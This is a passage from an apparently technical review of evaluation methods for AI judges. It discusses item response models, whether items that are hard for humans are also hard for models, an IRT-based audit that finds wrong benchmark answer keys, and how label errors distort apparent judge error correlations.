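Zhu applies the same criticism to Choi and colleagues, who treat a marginal reliability below 0.7 as a sign that a model is unfit to be a judge. Suppose a judge's estimates have an average uncertainty of 0.25. Marginal reliability is 0.8 if estimated quality has a variance of 1, but it falls to 0.5 on a more uniform set of items with a variance of 0.25. The judge then fails, though it is no less precise. A cut-off of 0.7 therefore partly tests the choice of items, although changing the prompt still reveals something about the judge.

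### Items that are hard for people and for models

An AI judge can rank items much as people do but have difficulty with different items than they do. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 1,600 news summaries. Eight people and 17 open-weight models scored each summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency with the source article, fluency and relevance. Each item is one summary judged on one of these dimensions.

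Cong and colleagues fitted a many-facet Rasch model to the people's scores and another to the models' scores. It gives the log odds of a score of $c+1$ rather than $c$ as

$$q_j - s_i - m_d - t_c$$

where $q_j$ is the quality of summary $j$, $s_i$ is how strict annotator $i$ is, $m_d$ is how hard high scores are to get on dimension $d$, and $t_c$ is the size of the step from $c$ to $c+1$. They then measured each item's "residual hardness", the average distance between the actual scores and those the fitted model predicts. The comparison needed human scores but no gold labels.

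Quality estimates from people and models had a correlation of 0.37, while their hardness estimates had a correlation of only 0.145. With only the three human experts and the seven largest models included, the rank correlation rose to 0.69 for quality but was still 0.09 for hardness. Consistency was harder for the models, with 75% of consistency items above the models' median hardness, compared with 51% above the median for people. Coherence was harder for people, with 57% of coherence items above their median, compared with 35% for the models.

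The low correlation for hardness may exaggerate the difference. Each human value is estimated from at most eight scores, and the resulting noise pulls correlations towards zero. An item can also look hard when the judges agree. The item response model gives a summary one quality for all four dimensions, so if every judge gives a fluent but false summary 5 for fluency and 1 for consistency, both items look hard. Some of the apparent difficulty with consistency could therefore come from AI judges agreeing that a well-written summary is wrong.

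If the difference is real, human disagreement is a poor predictor of which items will be hard for a model. Kohli used human disagreement to control for item difficulty and attributed only 7% of the panel's shortfall on MNLI to hard items. A measure of how hard items are for models might explain more of the shortfall.

### When the answer key is wrong

Item response models normally score annotators against a trusted key. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (May 2026), Land and Bikel instead used annotators to find errors in the key. The annotators were 114 AI models, the items were 20,986 questions from seven benchmarks, and the key was the published answers. Fitting the item response model required no new human labels.

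Their model adds a ceiling $d_j$ to the 3PL formula:

$$P(\text{match with the key}) = c_j + (d_j - c_j)\,\sigma\big(a_j(\theta_i - b_j)\big)$$

The ceiling is the chance that an extremely able model gives the published answer. Land and Bikel first estimated the models' abilities, mostly from questions that more able models tended to get right. They then fitted each question twice, with a ceiling of 1 and with a ceiling of 0, and compared the fits. With a ceiling of 0, more able models are less likely to give the published answer. If weak models give it half the time and strong ones only 10% of the time, the fit with a ceiling of 0 is better and the question is suspect.

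The answer key was wrong for 95% of the 200 questions that the method ranked as most suspect. That share was 81.5% when the questions were ranked with GLAD, and 91.5% when they were ranked by how many of the ten most able models disagreed with the key. The method needs a large panel of models, since its precision on the top 100 questions fell from 98% with all 114 models to 90% with 29 and 71% with seven.

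These figures depend on GPT-5.4's judgement of which keys were wrong. It weighed the opinions of several strong models, so a mistake that strong models share could count as an error in the key. Removing GPT-5.4 from the panel didn't change the precision on the top 100, but that doesn't rule out mistakes it shares with the other models. Land and Bikel acknowledge that one can't tell from the votes whether a key is wrong or stronger models agree on a tempting wrong answer. They recommend that people review the flagged questions before anyone changes the key.

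In the same audit, one annotator, the reward model Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, agreed with the suspect keys 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models. It may have learned the benchmark's labels, including the mistakes, but Land and Bikel couldn't check its training data.

Wrong gold labels can also make judges' errors look more correlated than they are. When a gold label is wrong, every judge that gives the right answer appears to make the same mistake. Suppose judges are right 96.5% of the time with independent errors, and 5% of the gold labels are wrong. The judges would then appear to be 92% accurate, with an error correlation of 0.55, almost exactly what Hossain and colleagues measured for the three leading models. Their pairs came from RewardBench 2, where Land and Bikel's method flagged about 10% of the questions, so 5% is plausible. Each of the three models disagreed with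 the gold labels on only about 30 of the 400 pairs, so experts could recheck all of these disagreements.
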